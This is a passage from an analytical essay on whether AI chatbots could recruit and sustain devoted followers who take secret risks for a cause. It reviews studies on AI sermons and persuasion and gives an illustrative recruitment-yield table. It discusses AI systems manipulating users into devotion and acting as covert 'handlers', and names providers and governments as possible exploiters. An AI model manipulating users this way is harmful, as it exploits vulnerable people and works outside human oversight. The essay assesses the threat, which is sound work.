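The Singapore study was a fairer test because visitors heard the same words whether a person or a robot delivered them. Visitors who heard the robot were also less willing to hand out leaflets for the temple. However, the researchers randomised days rather than visitors and had only two weeks, so a few unusually generous days could have affected the result. In the online study, people only predicted how committed they would feel if they heard the sermon at their own church.

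All three results agree with Henrich, but the effects were modest and came from a single sermon. The participants were also judging machines as preachers of an established religion, so they could compare them with human preachers. Someone whose doctrine came from a chatbot has no human preacher of it to compare the chatbot with. Today's chatbots also converse, which Mindar did not.

In the online study, readers thought the AI less credible largely because they thought it had less of a mind. After the researchers adjusted statistically for how readers perceived its mind, credibility and likability, the AI sermon came out 1.2 points ahead. Users who are convinced that a chatbot is awake and suffering, such as believers in spiral personas, may therefore trust it much more than these participants did. Nobody has tested this by changing how much of a mind people think an AI has.

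Trust in AI has also spread since then. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that one in three American adults think AI's spiritual guidance is as trustworthy as a pastor's. But people can trust advice without being willing to give anything up for the adviser.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The best recent experiments on persuasion show that AI can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint appeared in June, and a later version adds a follow-up survey.

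In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was human. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers. Its advantage seemed to come from how much it could say. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

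A fourth study measured action by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for fundraisers whose firm had worked for the charity for years.

The follow-up in September 2026 found that most of this had worn off. Among 2,782 people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance but not this survey.

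Even a lasting effect would not have been commitment. People gave up nothing by moving a slider, and the donors gave up at most £1, once, from money they had just received. None of them had to defend the choice to a spouse or repeat it every week. Membership in the Unification Church required far more than a friendly opinion and a pound.

The follow-up doesn't show what months of daily conversation would do, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. An average can also hide large changes in a few people, and only those changes would interest a recruiter. A lasting shift of 1.9 points could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in 20 moved 38 points and the rest went back to their old opinion.

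### Whether such followers would make good spies

A person could be devoted to an AI and still be a poor spy. Myers was useful because he had access to secrets, which few chatbot users have, and could keep quiet about his beliefs. The most active believers in spiral personas instead wrote manifestos and tried to win over other users, and Lemoine also made his beliefs public. A doctrine that urges followers to spread the message will attract people who want to talk about it.

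Flattery would also make an AI a bad supervisor. Handlers sometimes have to tell agents to wait, or to do something they dislike. When Michael Meisner grew tired of hiding and wanted to surrender, a chatbot that mostly agreed with him might have told him it was a brave decision. A less agreeable model could keep opposing such a decision, but users might find it a less appealing companion.

### A few recruits from a million users

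These weaknesses might not matter if a cause needed only a few people. Myers and his wife served Cuba for decades by themselves, and only five men released the sarin in Tokyo. An AI can talk to millions of people at once, so even a tiny success rate could produce a few who would accept serious risks.

The table works this out for one million users. The shares are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
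|---|---|---|---|
| Take up the doctrine | 1 in 10,000, or 100 people | 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people | 1 in 100, or 10,000 people |
| Of these, still committed after two years | 1%, or 1 person | 10%, or 100 people | 40%, or 4,000 people |
| Of these, would accept secret risks | 1%, or 0.01 of a person | 3%, or 3 people | 10%, or 400 people |

The low rate for taking up the doctrine matches the rough estimate of one spiral persona for every 10,000 daily ChatGPT users. In the last column, 40% stay, which is about the share of Barker's joiners who lasted two years, although those people had moved into a community. The other shares are guesses. Applying Barker's rate of nearly 4% to the whole million would give almost 40,000 lasting followers, but her workshop guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church.

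The high answer is 40,000 times the low one. In the low case, a recruiter would need 100 million users to find one suitable person. Two years is also a short time. If a fifth of the 4,000 durable followers in the high case left every year, only about five would remain after another 30 years. Departures usually slow, so five is probably too few, but nobody knows how quickly followers of an AI would leave.

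More recruits also mean more people who leave and could inform on the cause. Suppose one leaver in 1,000 goes to the authorities. In the low case, 99 people leave within two years, and the chance that at least one informs is about 9%. The chance is 59% with the 900 leavers in the middle case and more than 99% with the 6,000 in the high case.

Someone who left after dealing only with a chatbot might not know any other followers, whereas Elizabeth Bentley could name dozens of Soviet sources. But he could still hand over his conversations. If the same model had used similar phrases with everyone, its provider could search other conversations for those phrases and perhaps find the other followers.

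Providers can also interrupt the relationship by withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or by updating it in a way that makes it contradict what it used to teach. A human movement can explain a change of doctrine at a meeting, but a chatbot's follower may discover the change suddenly and without explanation. Followers can partly get around this by copying a persona into another company's model, and no provider can withdraw a model that people run on their own computers.

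This protection also depends on who wants the followers. The essay in The Conversation warns that an AI's designers could exploit its worshippers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build and control it. A company or government that used its own model to promote a cause would have no reason to withdraw the model, and could read followers' doubts as they typed them.
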